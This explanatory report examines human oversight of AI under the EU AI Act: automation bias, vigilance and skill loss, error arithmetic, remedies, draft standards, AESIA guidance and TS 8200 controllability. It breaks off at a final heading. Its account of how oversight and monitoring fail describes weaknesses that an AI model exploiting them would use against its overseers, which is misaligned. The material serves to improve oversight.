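Doctors did poorly on a subtler task. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which physicians decided whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In the second experiment, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment. The physicians did not notice, and they were no better at spotting the AI's errors than lay people in an earlier study. Their medical knowledge could not help them much because the treatment was invented, so they had to notice that outcomes did not fit the AI's labels.

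The broadest evidence suggests that people are more likely to reject an AI's correct advice than to give up a correct answer for its wrong one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to its answer in only 34% of cases where it correctly contradicted their first judgement, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

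Although these people trusted the AI too little, its wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points compared with people who saw no advice. Its correct advice raised accuracy by about five and a half points. A plausible reason this differs from the Greek result is that people defend an opinion they already hold, whereas the teachers started from somebody else's mark.

#### Why a good system can get worse under oversight

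Rieger and colleagues (2025) examine why highly reliable systems often lead to disappointing results once a person is involved. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the same pattern in radiology, baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews. A person with AI usually does better than a person alone, but often worse than the AI alone.

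Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a system gets 980 of 1,000 cases right, and an overseer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly rejects 5% of its correct outputs. The overseer removes 12 errors and adds 49, so the thousand cases end with 57 errors instead of 20. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false override rate, oversight reduces the number of errors only when

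*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If a system makes errors in 2% of its outputs and the overseer catches 60% of them, the overseer will reject more correct outputs than wrong ones once they reject over about 1.2% of the correct outputs. This threshold falls as the system's error rate falls.

The result changes when some errors do more harm than others. If a missed tumour does ten times the harm of an unnecessary second scan, catching 12 tumours prevents much more harm than 49 extra scans cause. The purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risk rather than to maximise accuracy, so an overseer who lowers overall accuracy could still serve that purpose.

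### Earlier research, and what has happened since

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Designers automate what they can, which leaves the operator mostly to watch a process that almost always runs well and to take over when it doesn't. The operator therefore handles the hardest situations with little practice. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but Gaube and colleagues still list passive monitoring and fading skill among the open challenges for AI.

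In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask. Worse, in Green's view, the policies make flawed tools easier to adopt because the promise of a human check reassures people. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. The Joint Research Centre's result supports the first claim, at least for discrimination. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has since called many common assumptions about how people monitor decision-making systems overly optimistic.

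Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but roughly a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options. Combining the two tended to improve on the better performer's results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

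Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved enormously since then. If the pattern still holds, there are now more tasks on which involving a person makes the result worse. That would be a reason to give overseers a narrower job, such as checking the cases where the system is weakest. It wouldn't be a reason to remove them, because average accuracy on a test set is weak evidence about the rare, harmful failures that oversight is supposed to catch.

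### Why overseers fail

#### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

The best-known controlled study of the first form is probably Dratsch et al. (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced. Earlier work on computer-aided mammography also covers the second form. In-Mind cites a 2004 experiment in which flawed output led radiologists to miss cancers.

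Advice can also narrow what people think about. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied airline pilots choosing where to divert. In one scenario, it was tempting to pick Hanover without considering traffic there. One of eight pilots did so without AI, compared with six, four and three of eight with three versions of an AI aid. With groups this small, only the largest difference is hard to attribute to chance. An interface can also steer an overseer without recommending anything. Some pilots found it hard to ignore red highlights on slightly wet runways, even though they considered them unimportant.

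#### Loss of vigilance

Watching for rare errors is dull and usually turns up nothing. Bainbridge cited laboratory work suggesting that even motivated people cannot watch for rare events for much more than half an hour. An overseer whose system errs once in 500 outputs may go days without seeing a mistake, and will reasonably start to look less closely.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, observed that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This is sensible if confident predictions are nearly always right, but it also means that people scrutinize confident errors the least.

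#### Loss of skill

People who rely on an AI system get less practice at the task they are supposed to check, which may erode their skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If most of it reflects lost skill, employers can't assume that competent overseers will stay competent.

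#### Time pressure

Human reviewers with too much to check can miss serious errors even without AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases at a Los Angeles court, which can rule for the creditor when the debtor never responds. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements against a file that averages 55 pages. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

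Experiments that directly vary the time pressure on AI overseers would be better evidence, but reviewers who miss a creditor's errors in a four-minute review would probably miss an AI system's errors too. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets often reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

#### The overseer's own prejudice

An overseer can also introduce errors. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a fair AI reduced gender bias in decisions, but the participants' own biases still affected the outcome. An overseer who prefers male candidates may accept a biased ranking and override a fair one, and the override will look like diligent oversight in the log.

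Bias against AI systems has a similar effect. In-Mind suggests that people override good systems because they underestimate them, trust human judgement more and want to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to AI predictions, partly because they overrate their own judgement.

### Which remedies have worked?

**Training** helps most clearly when it includes failures. In a process-control simulation with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees experience rare faults in a decision aid. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not fully solve the problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a personnel selection experiment in which people who were told about system errors checked more, whereas reminding people of their responsibility made no such difference.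 People who checked more also tended to choose better applicants.

**Explanations** have a disappointing record. Berger and colleagues found that, among expert dermatologists, explained advice was no more accurate in practice than plain advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that when an algorithm was badly wrong, performance fell by over 100% on the researchers' measure of decision quality, even when data that contradicted the algorithm's prediction were on display. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can easily make decisions worse. Explanations that point to evidence a person can check seem more promising than those that describe the model's reasoning, and the court study below used the first kind.

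**Showing an AI's uncertainty** helps only if the uncertainty is accurate. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (2025) had 100 people judge control delays in a simulated robot, then used the person's answer or the AI's, whichever was given with more confidence. This raised joint accuracy when the AI was well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matched how often it was right. Pairing people with a poorly calibrated AI made them perform worse.

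*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where the AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. A form of help called "Top-2" raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right. On the items it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. So the help did not mislead people when the AI was wrong, but it did not clearly help them either.

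**Making people decide first** has the most evidence behind it. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think before they see or accept advice reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

Berger and colleagues went further and did not show the human the AI's answer. In their scheme, a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Applied to the existing data, the scheme beat ordinary AI advice by 4.45 percentage points on average, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

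But the gain came from people accepting more correct AI answers. On cases the AI got wrong, the scheme was about 12 points less accurate than simply showing people the AI's advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. A company that wants the most right answers overall should probably still consider the scheme.

### Is it enough to make overseers aware of the bias?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, and as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They make three main objections to the awareness duty.

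Laux and Ruschemeier first object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training, incentives and who gets the job, all of which affect automation bias. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think its requirement for competent, trained overseers should oblige deployers to address the bias as far as they control its causes.

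Second, awareness is very hard to prove because it is a state of mind. One bad decision doesn't show that the overseer was biased, and people often disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the rate for men as a sign of unfairness. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list may have deferred to the tool or made a defensible judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as implausibly fast approvals.

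They also worry that providers may treat the duty as a mere notification requirement and put a warning in the manual. Or providers may encourage overseers to distrust the system so much that they reject correct outputs, which would harm the people whose cases are being decided.

The experiments largely support this. The evidence on time, skill and incentives supports the first objection, since a provider can do little about a court's caseload. The remedies that increased checking gave people experience of failures or information about them, not just a general notice that automation bias exists. A provider who relies on a paragraph in the manual has very little evidence that it works. The worry about overcorrection looks serious because people already ignore two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicts them.

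Awareness of automation bias would also not correct the overseer's own prejudice. A recruiter who is well aware of the danger of trusting a machine could use that danger as a reason to override it in favour of candidates they already preferred.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the latest state of research, so that providers have to keep up with what is known about automation bias and its remedies. This would be better than a fixed list of measures, but compliance would be hard to assess because research findings conflict. They mention testing each oversight arrangement for the bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. The cost seems easier to justify than they suggest for systems that make thousands of decisions about people.

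Two further gaps concern which rules apply. Some systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because their providers judge that they only support a human assessment and pose no significant risk. Because of automation bias, such a system may influence decisions more than its provider admits, yet Article 14 does not apply to it. Data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the automated score was decisive for the final decision, even where a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an employer could satisfy the AI Act's awareness duty and still be making automated decisions in that sense.

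### When people and AI do better together

The Los Angeles researchers also built an assistant to help with the court's backlog, and a test of it produced one of the better results for oversight. The assistant used a language model to recommend whether a case met each of seven legal requirements, and linked each recommendation to quotes or tables in the file. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant.

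Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than unaided students, and 26% faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. On six of the seven requirements, they were more accurate than both the unaided students and the AI alone. The exception was a check that the amounts requested were consistent, where the AI scored 93% and the students using it 91%. The advantage over the AI alone was not statistically significant.

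The gains were largest for facts that took a long search to find but only a glance to check. For example, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt at the time the original lender wrote it off. In general, a person who can verify an answer faster than they could produce it has a real chance of catching a wrong one, and a quote with a page number makes verification fast. A "suitability" score from 0 to 100 gives the overseer nothing comparable to check.

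The conditions were generous, however. The students had 80 minutes of training, an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case, more than twice the time the court's attorneys have. They also reviewed only twelve cases each, which left little time for their vigilance to fade. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and want a more realistic trial at the court.

The results were less favourable to AI when the task was checking research. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of assessing whether social-science findings can be reproduced. People who used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by the AI, so human judgement evidently added something, but they did not do measurably better than people working without AI.

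## What must a standard on human oversight specify?

A standard on human oversight must specify which risks the overseer is there to reduce, how quickly they must act, what they need to see and know, and how much of this the provider can leave to the deployer. The draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, has clauses on all of these, according to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The list is free, but DIN sells the full draft from €105.20. The list gives only clause titles and page numbers, so it doesn't show how strict any clause is.

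The finished standard may be easier to obtain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) notes that in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards.

The draft has received little public commentary. The British consultation page, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows four comments. A complaint to the European Ombudsman asked for the minutes and working documents of standards committees to be made public, which would let outsiders see why the drafters made their choices.

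The contents could still change considerably. The sister draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and did not get the required approval at its public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers concrete measures in a free guideline to Article 14. The guideline came out of a pilot "sandbox", in which companies worked through the AI Act's requirements with authorities and advisers. It is not binding, and AESIA intends it to help companies until the harmonised standards arrive.

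### Starting from the risks

The draft covers risk management before interface design. Its first step is to identify risk scenarios, which describe how something could go wrong and hurt somebody. For a CV-sorting tool, one scenario might be that the tool gives low ranks to people with career breaks, a recruiter who works down from the top never opens their files, and the company rejects qualified parents. An overseer who has only been told to "watch for errors" would probably miss this. The designer also needs the scenario to know that the screen should show career breaks.

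Scenarios also help a provider decide whether a person is the right safeguard. The companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has a clause on the "hierarchy of risk control". In product safety, such a hierarchy normally puts removing a danger by design first, guarding against it second, and warnings and instructions last. If a provider can stop the tool from penalising career breaks, it should do that before asking a recruiter to watch for it.

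Each scenario needs a reaction timeframe, because an overseer who always intervenes too late provides no protection. The draft also has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Without that clause, providers of very fast systems would be tempted to assign an overseer anyway and treat the risk as covered.

Another clause covers how the provider selects and documents its measures. An assessor must be able to trace each scenario to a measure, and each measure to evidence that it works. If the provider doesn't record these links, it can present an impressive dashboard that addresses none of the dangers it identified.

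The clause on "overload and conflict" covers two ways a sensible oversight arrangement can fail. Overload occurs when, for example, an overseer who can handle 50 cases a day receives 400. The title doesn't specify which conflicts the clause covers, but conflicts over responsibility are a danger. When Gaube and colleagues documented a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. For air traffic control, they list workload and unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as ways oversight can fail.

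Oversight assignments need review because they go out of date. A trained overseer may leave, the caseload may double, or an update may change the kinds of mistakes the system makes. AESIA asks organisations to pay special attention to new versions of the data or the model. If an organisation checks its overseers only at launch, its records could describe an arrangement that no longer exists.

### The three families of measures

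The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The three types make different demands on people, so a standard needs separate requirements for each.

**Retrospective review** takes place after outputs have taken effect, often on a sample. A standard has to address how large that sample is and how it is chosen, because a small one can miss a fault. If a system errs in 1% of its decisions, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 61% chance of seeing no errors. With 300 decisions, the chance falls to about 5%.

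Review also depends on good logs, which Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers. AESIA wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person did. A reviewer who sees only the final decision can't tell whether overseers ever disagree with the system.

In **alert-triggered intervention**, an alert prompts the overseer to step in. This saves attention, but the overseer may never look at a failure that doesn't trigger an alert. Making the alert more sensitive can catch more failures, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the alert goes off for 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. The overseer gets 116 alerts, 98 of them false, and will soon learn to dismiss them. A standard must therefore specify what triggers an alert, who receives it and what happens if nobody responds.

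Basing the alert on a known cause of errors often helps. In the hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI scores recorded interviews using their transcripts. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. A warning tool therefore tracks audio quality and transcription errors, so the hiring manager knows when to ignore the score and assess the applicant independently.

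**Continuous monitoring** means that a person follows the system as it runs, as air traffic controllers do when they compare predicted flight paths with radar. It's the only family that gives a person a chance to catch a fast-developing problem that no alert covers. But people's attention fades, so requiring it would achieve little without limits on how long each person watches and how many systems they watch at once.

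The draft has no separate heading for approval of each output before it takes effect, except for biometric identification. This is a little surprising, since the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI included prior human validation alongside later review, real-time monitoring and limits built in at the design stage, as Griesel and Matschak (2025) describe in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. The draft may deal with prior approval under another heading. If it doesn't, the provider of a benefits tool that needs an official to approve every recommendation will have trouble telling which heading covers its product.

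AESIA usually recommends prior approval for high-risk systems, even when there are many decisions to approve. It is wary of "human-on-the-loop" oversight, its term for human intervention after the system has acted, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. That is a good reason to require approval first, but approving hundreds of decisions a day makes automation bias more likely. For high volumes, it seems more sensible to require prior approval for the riskiest cases and review a random sample of decisions later.

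### What the provider can leave to the deployer

Article 14 lets a provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer. The draft needs its clause on the conditions for doing so, because without it a provider could leave every difficult problem to the deployer by writing "the customer must ensure adequate supervision" in the manual.

The draft also limits how far measures implemented by deployers can deal with residual risk, the risk that remains after other measures, but the heading doesn't show where the limit lies. Some limit is necessary because a provider has an incentive to be optimistic about its customers' staff. If it assumes that they will catch 90 of every 100 errors and they catch only 60, four times as many errors get through as planned. This could happen if the provider tested with rested volunteers but the customer relies on night-shift staff.

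Another clause covers notifications that the deployer sets up. For example, a hospital might have to route a scanner's warning through its own paging system. If the provider doesn't specify what the message must contain and how fast it must arrive, the warning could sit unread in an inbox over a weekend.

AESIA makes the deployer responsible for choosing the system's level of autonomy and the provider responsible for building the mechanisms to support it. This fits awkwardly with Article 14, under which the provider identifies the oversight measures before selling the system. A hospital, for example, knows its wards better than a software company does, but it usually knows much less about when the software fails. The standard needs to make the provider share what it knows about those failures before the deployer chooses the level of autonomy.

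### Helping the overseer understand the system

The draft has separate clauses on support for interpreting outputs and on training material for overseers, whom it calls "designated persons". Both are necessary because a person can learn the system's general weaknesses in training and still not know what a score of 62 means for a particular applicant.

AESIA recommends adapting explanations to the people who use them. In its example of a system that proposes financial aid for families, officials need to see how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families receive similar amounts. Technicians need the same information in technical terms. Families need to know why the system proposed a particular amount or a refusal, and what would have to be different for their application to succeed (a counterfactual explanation).

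Counterfactual explanations help an applicant challenge a refusal, but the official needs evidence to check, such as a link to the payslip or medical letter behind the recommendation. If a standard required only "an explanation", a provider could comply with a fluent paragraph without that evidence.

AESIA wants organisations to test whether people have absorbed their training. It also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately places known mistakes, called seeded errors, among its outputs. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it for training and for testing before launch.

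AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because a seeded error in live use could cause harm. Using forced errors fits well with the evidence that people check more after experiencing failures. However, AESIA sets no pass mark, so a doctor who misses half the wrong doses may complete the exercise as fully as one who catches them all. The European draft has clauses on a single page covering both awareness of automation bias and testing for it.

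### Two reviewers for a face match

Remote biometric identification has five clauses of its own because the AI Act requires two people to confirm a match. One clause covers technical means of preventing identifications from being released before they are reviewed. Without them, a guard could stop someone as soon as a name appears, and the two reviews would be a formality carried out afterwards.

A standard must also address the reviewers' independence. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, both accept the same false match only 4% of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always follows it, the figure is 20%, the same as with one reviewer. Full independence is unlikely even with separate screens, since both people see the same machine suggestion and the same blurred photograph, so the real figure will probably be between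 4% and 20%.

The other three clauses cover the review process and its interface, documentation, and the reviewers' competence. AESIA gives much less detailed advice on the subject, asking for a procedure that ensures separate verification by two people.

### Instructions for use and technical documentation

The draft's final requirements cover two sets of documents. The instructions for use tell the deployer how to oversee the system, while the technical documentation lets authorities check the provider's work. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) by VDE, a German engineering association that followed the work at an earlier stage, the instructions will list the skills that the deployer's overseers need. Without this list, a hospital may assign oversight to whoever is available and discover only after an accident that the person lacked the necessary skills.

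AESIA lists 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare. The first 24 cover eight subjects, such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. For each subject, the deployer writes down its requirements, and the provider supplies manuals for the system and for the monitoring interface. Only the last eight documents are specific to oversight, including the governance procedure, a description of the forced-error mode and instructions for interrupting the system.

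No document on the list specifically records how well overseers perform. A small company could spend its whole budget on the first 24 documents and never find out whether anyone notices a wrong output. A shorter list that included one page of results on overseers' performance would be more useful to an assessor.

### Filling in a template for head scans

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, which they developed from a 2025 research seminar. It begins with the "task layer", meaning the work that the AI system does or supports, the people who do it with the system, and the organisation around them. An "oversight layer" then describes the people, tools and rules for watching over that work. It can be divided into three:

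- real-time oversight of individual outputs;
- systemic oversight of patterns across many cases;
- compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

For each of these, the template covers how people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Four teams filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and reading head scans.

In the head-scan example, an AI analyses CT images of patients who may have bleeding in the brain or a stroke. It flags suspicious scans, highlights regions and suggests which scans a radiologist should read first. It may do badly when the patient moved, has had surgery or was scanned on an unfamiliar machine. The radiologist can ignore the AI's output and signs the report. The organisation runs night shifts, uses outsourced readers and sets targets for reporting times.

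The oversight layer, condensed from the version by Gaube and colleagues, looks like this:

| Layer | Who oversees | What they monitor | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reading the scans | AI flags and confidence scores, compared with the image and the patient's history | Continuously during work | Override the AI, reorder cases, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team |
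| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Retrain the model, change the interface, restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, signs of unapproved use | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Require retraining, restrict use, withdraw approval |

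Suppose a software update on one scanner changes its images slightly, and the AI starts to miss small bleeds. Each radiologist might see one missed bleed, write a correct report and think no more of it. The systemic team would see that the overrides cluster on one machine and could suspend the AI there, but with a monthly review the fault could go unnoticed for four weeks. Once the fault is found, a compliance officer could check whether the hospital must report it to the manufacturer or the regulator.

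Filling in the table also shows that the real-time layer handles missed bleeds less well than false alarms. The radiologist opens a wrongly flagged healthy scan early and sees the mistake, but a scan with a missed bleed stays further down the list, and the radiologist can't correct the error before opening it. The patient's safety then depends on how long an unflagged scan can wait. The completed example mentions targets for reporting times but sets no maximum wait.

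The European draft seems better suited to exposing this gap because it has a clause on reaction time, whereas the template covers how often people monitor but not how long they have to react. The template does cover the overseers' goals and the organisation's constraints, which no heading in the draft names, although the clause on "human factors" may touch on them. One such constraint, a reporting target that penalises radiologists for taking a second look, could undo everything the provider does to support oversight.

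The template is a way of thinking a system through, and users can leave out boxes that don't apply. Gaube and colleagues showed that people can fill it in and that doing so reveals problems. They didn't test whether hospitals that use it catch more errors.

### One standard for every sector?

BSI describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector". Standards writers call such a standard horizontal, as opposed to a sectoral standard for, say, medical devices.

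A horizontal standard has advantages. A company that sells the same scheduling software to hospitals and supermarkets can follow one document. The standard also provides some rules for uses such as recruitment and exam scoring, which lack the long tradition of safety standards found in medicine or aviation. One committee has already spent years on a single set of standards, so writing a separate set for each sector would be unlikely to be quicker.

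The main objection to a standard written for everyone is that it tends to be vague. In a 2025 thesis, Mélanie Gornet argues that standards bodies keep their standards general to avoid hard choices about values. The resulting standards resemble the ethics charters they were supposed to make practical, and are too imprecise to guide compliance.

Insulin delivery shows how badly general advice can fit a particular product. In AESIA's example, a doctor validates each dose before the patient takes it, following AESIA's usual recommendation of prior approval. Gaube and colleagues describe a pump that adjusts background insulin by itself, often while the patient sleeps. The patient is the main overseer and can suspend the automation, and clinicians review the data every three months. Requiring a doctor to approve every adjustment would defeat the purpose of such a pump. AESIA warns that its examples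 are for teaching and don't come from real deployments.

Galisai (2026) proposes a layered compromise. Horizontal standards would define the process a provider must follow and the evidence it must produce. Sectoral "profiles" would add thresholds and acceptance criteria. For head scans, the general standard could require a maximum waiting time for unflagged scans, and a profile written with radiologists could set the number of minutes.

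An earlier version of the European draft, which combined oversight with logging and transparency, was closer to this. ISS (2025), Serbia's standards institute, described it as high-level requirements and a method for adapting them to specific domains or applications. The 2026 contents list has no heading for such a method. Losing it would be a pity, because a shared method would help sectors that have to write their own details.

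CEN and CENELEC have tried another way of fitting general rules into a sector. The enquiry draft of *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) lets a company, such as a maker of medical devices, add the new requirements to its existing quality system instead of running a separate one for AI. This works well for procedures and records. It helps less with oversight, where the difficult question is often how long a person has to act, which may be seconds or hours.

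Legislators have settled the matter for some products. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in products covered by one group of sectoral laws, including those on cars and aircraft. For other products, Galisai's layers seem the best option, provided somebody writes the profiles. Radiologists' professional bodies could write one for radiology, but it is much less clear who would write one for recruitment, where employers, software companies and unions want different things.

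### Who should set the thresholds?

Where no sectoral profile exists, the provider may set its own threshold for passing. For example, CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management would require providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

There is a good argument for letting the provider set its own criteria, because Article 14 calls for measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider knows the product best. But the provider also profits from lenient criteria. Two companies could sell nearly identical head-scan tools, with one company expecting radiologists to catch half of the bleeds the tool misses and the other expecting them to catch 90%. An assessor who checked each company only against its own criteria could pass both. The risk management draft has an annex on objective evidence for such criteria,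 but it is informative, so it doesn't set requirements.

Fixed thresholds would make products comparable and leave less room for self-serving choices, but a plausible threshold can favor the less safe system. Suppose an old tool misses 50 bleeds a year and radiologists catch 40 of them, a hit rate of 80%. A better tool misses only 10, but these are faint, and radiologists catch five. The hit rate falls to 50%, even though five bleeds go undetected instead of ten. If a standard required a hit rate of 70%, the old tool would pass and the safer one would fail.

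A fixed limit on remaining harm would avoid this problem, but the acceptable amount differs between a missed bleed and a badly ranked CV. The general standard could more easily specify what providers measure and how, and require them to publish and justify their threshold. Sectoral profiles could then add a mandatory minimum. This would also fit the European Commission's request, which asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable assessment methods where applicable.

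Without a profile for recruitment, an employer choosing between two CV-sorting tools would still have to judge whether either provider's threshold was good enough. If the providers published their thresholds, the employer could at least compare them, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could ask why the company bought the tool with the lower threshold.

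## How does a person take control in time?

To take control in time, a person must notice a problem, work out what to do and change what the system does before anyone is harmed. Whether they can depends on how the system hands over control, what actions it offers and how fast the danger develops. Some dangers develop too fast for anyone to respond, so other safeguards have to protect against them.

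### How TS 8200 describes control

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), describes controllability as "a technical prerequisite of human oversight" and sets two conditions for it. The system must be able to show its state to a controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A controller can be an authorised person or "another external agent", such as a second piece of software.

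A **system state** is a stage or phase of a system's operation. At a waterworks where AI software decides how much chlorine to add to the water, the states could include normal dosing, a paused pump and a flush of the tank. TS 8200 recommends states that are meaningful, last long enough to test, and are observable by qualified people. The operator can observe the state by requesting a value from the software, receiving a signal such as an alarm, or watching what the pump physically does.

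For many AI systems, the list of states is never complete, because nobody can fully determine in advance what a deep-learning model (a large neural network trained on data) will produce. TS 8200 classifies uncertain states as unsafe. This is a sensible default, because an operator who can't tell whether a pump is dosing properly should act as if it isn't.

A system can also work exactly as specified and still be unsafe, for example if somebody entered the wrong chlorine target. The specification's own example is the opposite case, a credit tool that fails by wrongly blocking a loan but doesn't enter an unsafe state. That fits poorly with the AI Act, which treats credit scoring as high-risk because a wrong refusal can seriously harm the applicant.

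**Control points** are the parts of the interface where a controller can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. The **span of control** is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. To correct an overdose, the operator needs the dose setting and the outlet valve, but not the function that retrains the model. The operator can't finish the job if the span is too narrow, but too wide a span gives a hurried operator more ways to make things worse.

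A controller "engages" control when it takes over a set of control points and "disengages" when it releases them. A **transfer of control** requires both, as when the software releases the pump and the operator takes it over. The transfer doesn't include any action that follows, so the log may show "operator in control" while the operator is still reading the screen and the pump is still overdosing.

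When the operator does act, the system starts internal operations to change state, and may then need time to adapt while its surroundings respond. Cutting the chlorine dose might take a second, but the level in the tank could take half an hour to fall. If the change fails, the system may return to its original state and try again, which takes more time.

TS 8200 treats the cost of control and the cost of transferring it separately. The cost of control includes time, energy, materials and effects on the surroundings. Flushing the tank, for example, wastes water and may interrupt the supply. The cost of transfer includes what the operator must do before changing anything, such as walking to the control room, logging in and reading the situation. Under the standard, a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupt both sides as little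 as possible. Cost also affects whether people intervene at all, since an operator who loses twenty minutes' work at every takeover will hesitate to take over on a hunch.

#### Uncertainty on both sides

During a handover, the person may be unsure what the system is doing, and the system may not reliably detect what the person is doing. Recent studies show two versions of this problem in cars with "Level 2" automation, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises.

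*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers on real roads. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, so the driver and the system briefly controlled the car at the same time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested two cars on a track and found that whenever a car warned that it was leaving its lane, its lane-keeping function switched off immediately. If the driver took the warning to mean that the car was correcting itself, nobody would be steering.

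A clear confirmation of who has control would reduce both problems, and TS 8200 allows for such a confirmation as part of engagement. The system also needs some assurance that the person is ready. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping in cars whose drivers may do other things until the car prompts them to take over. According to UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, any on-board display the driver is using for something else must switch off as soon as the car issues that prompt. ISO's *Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) gives guidance on monitoring the driver's state in Level 2 cars. An alert on an unattended office screen has no such safeguard.

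### Four ways to intervene

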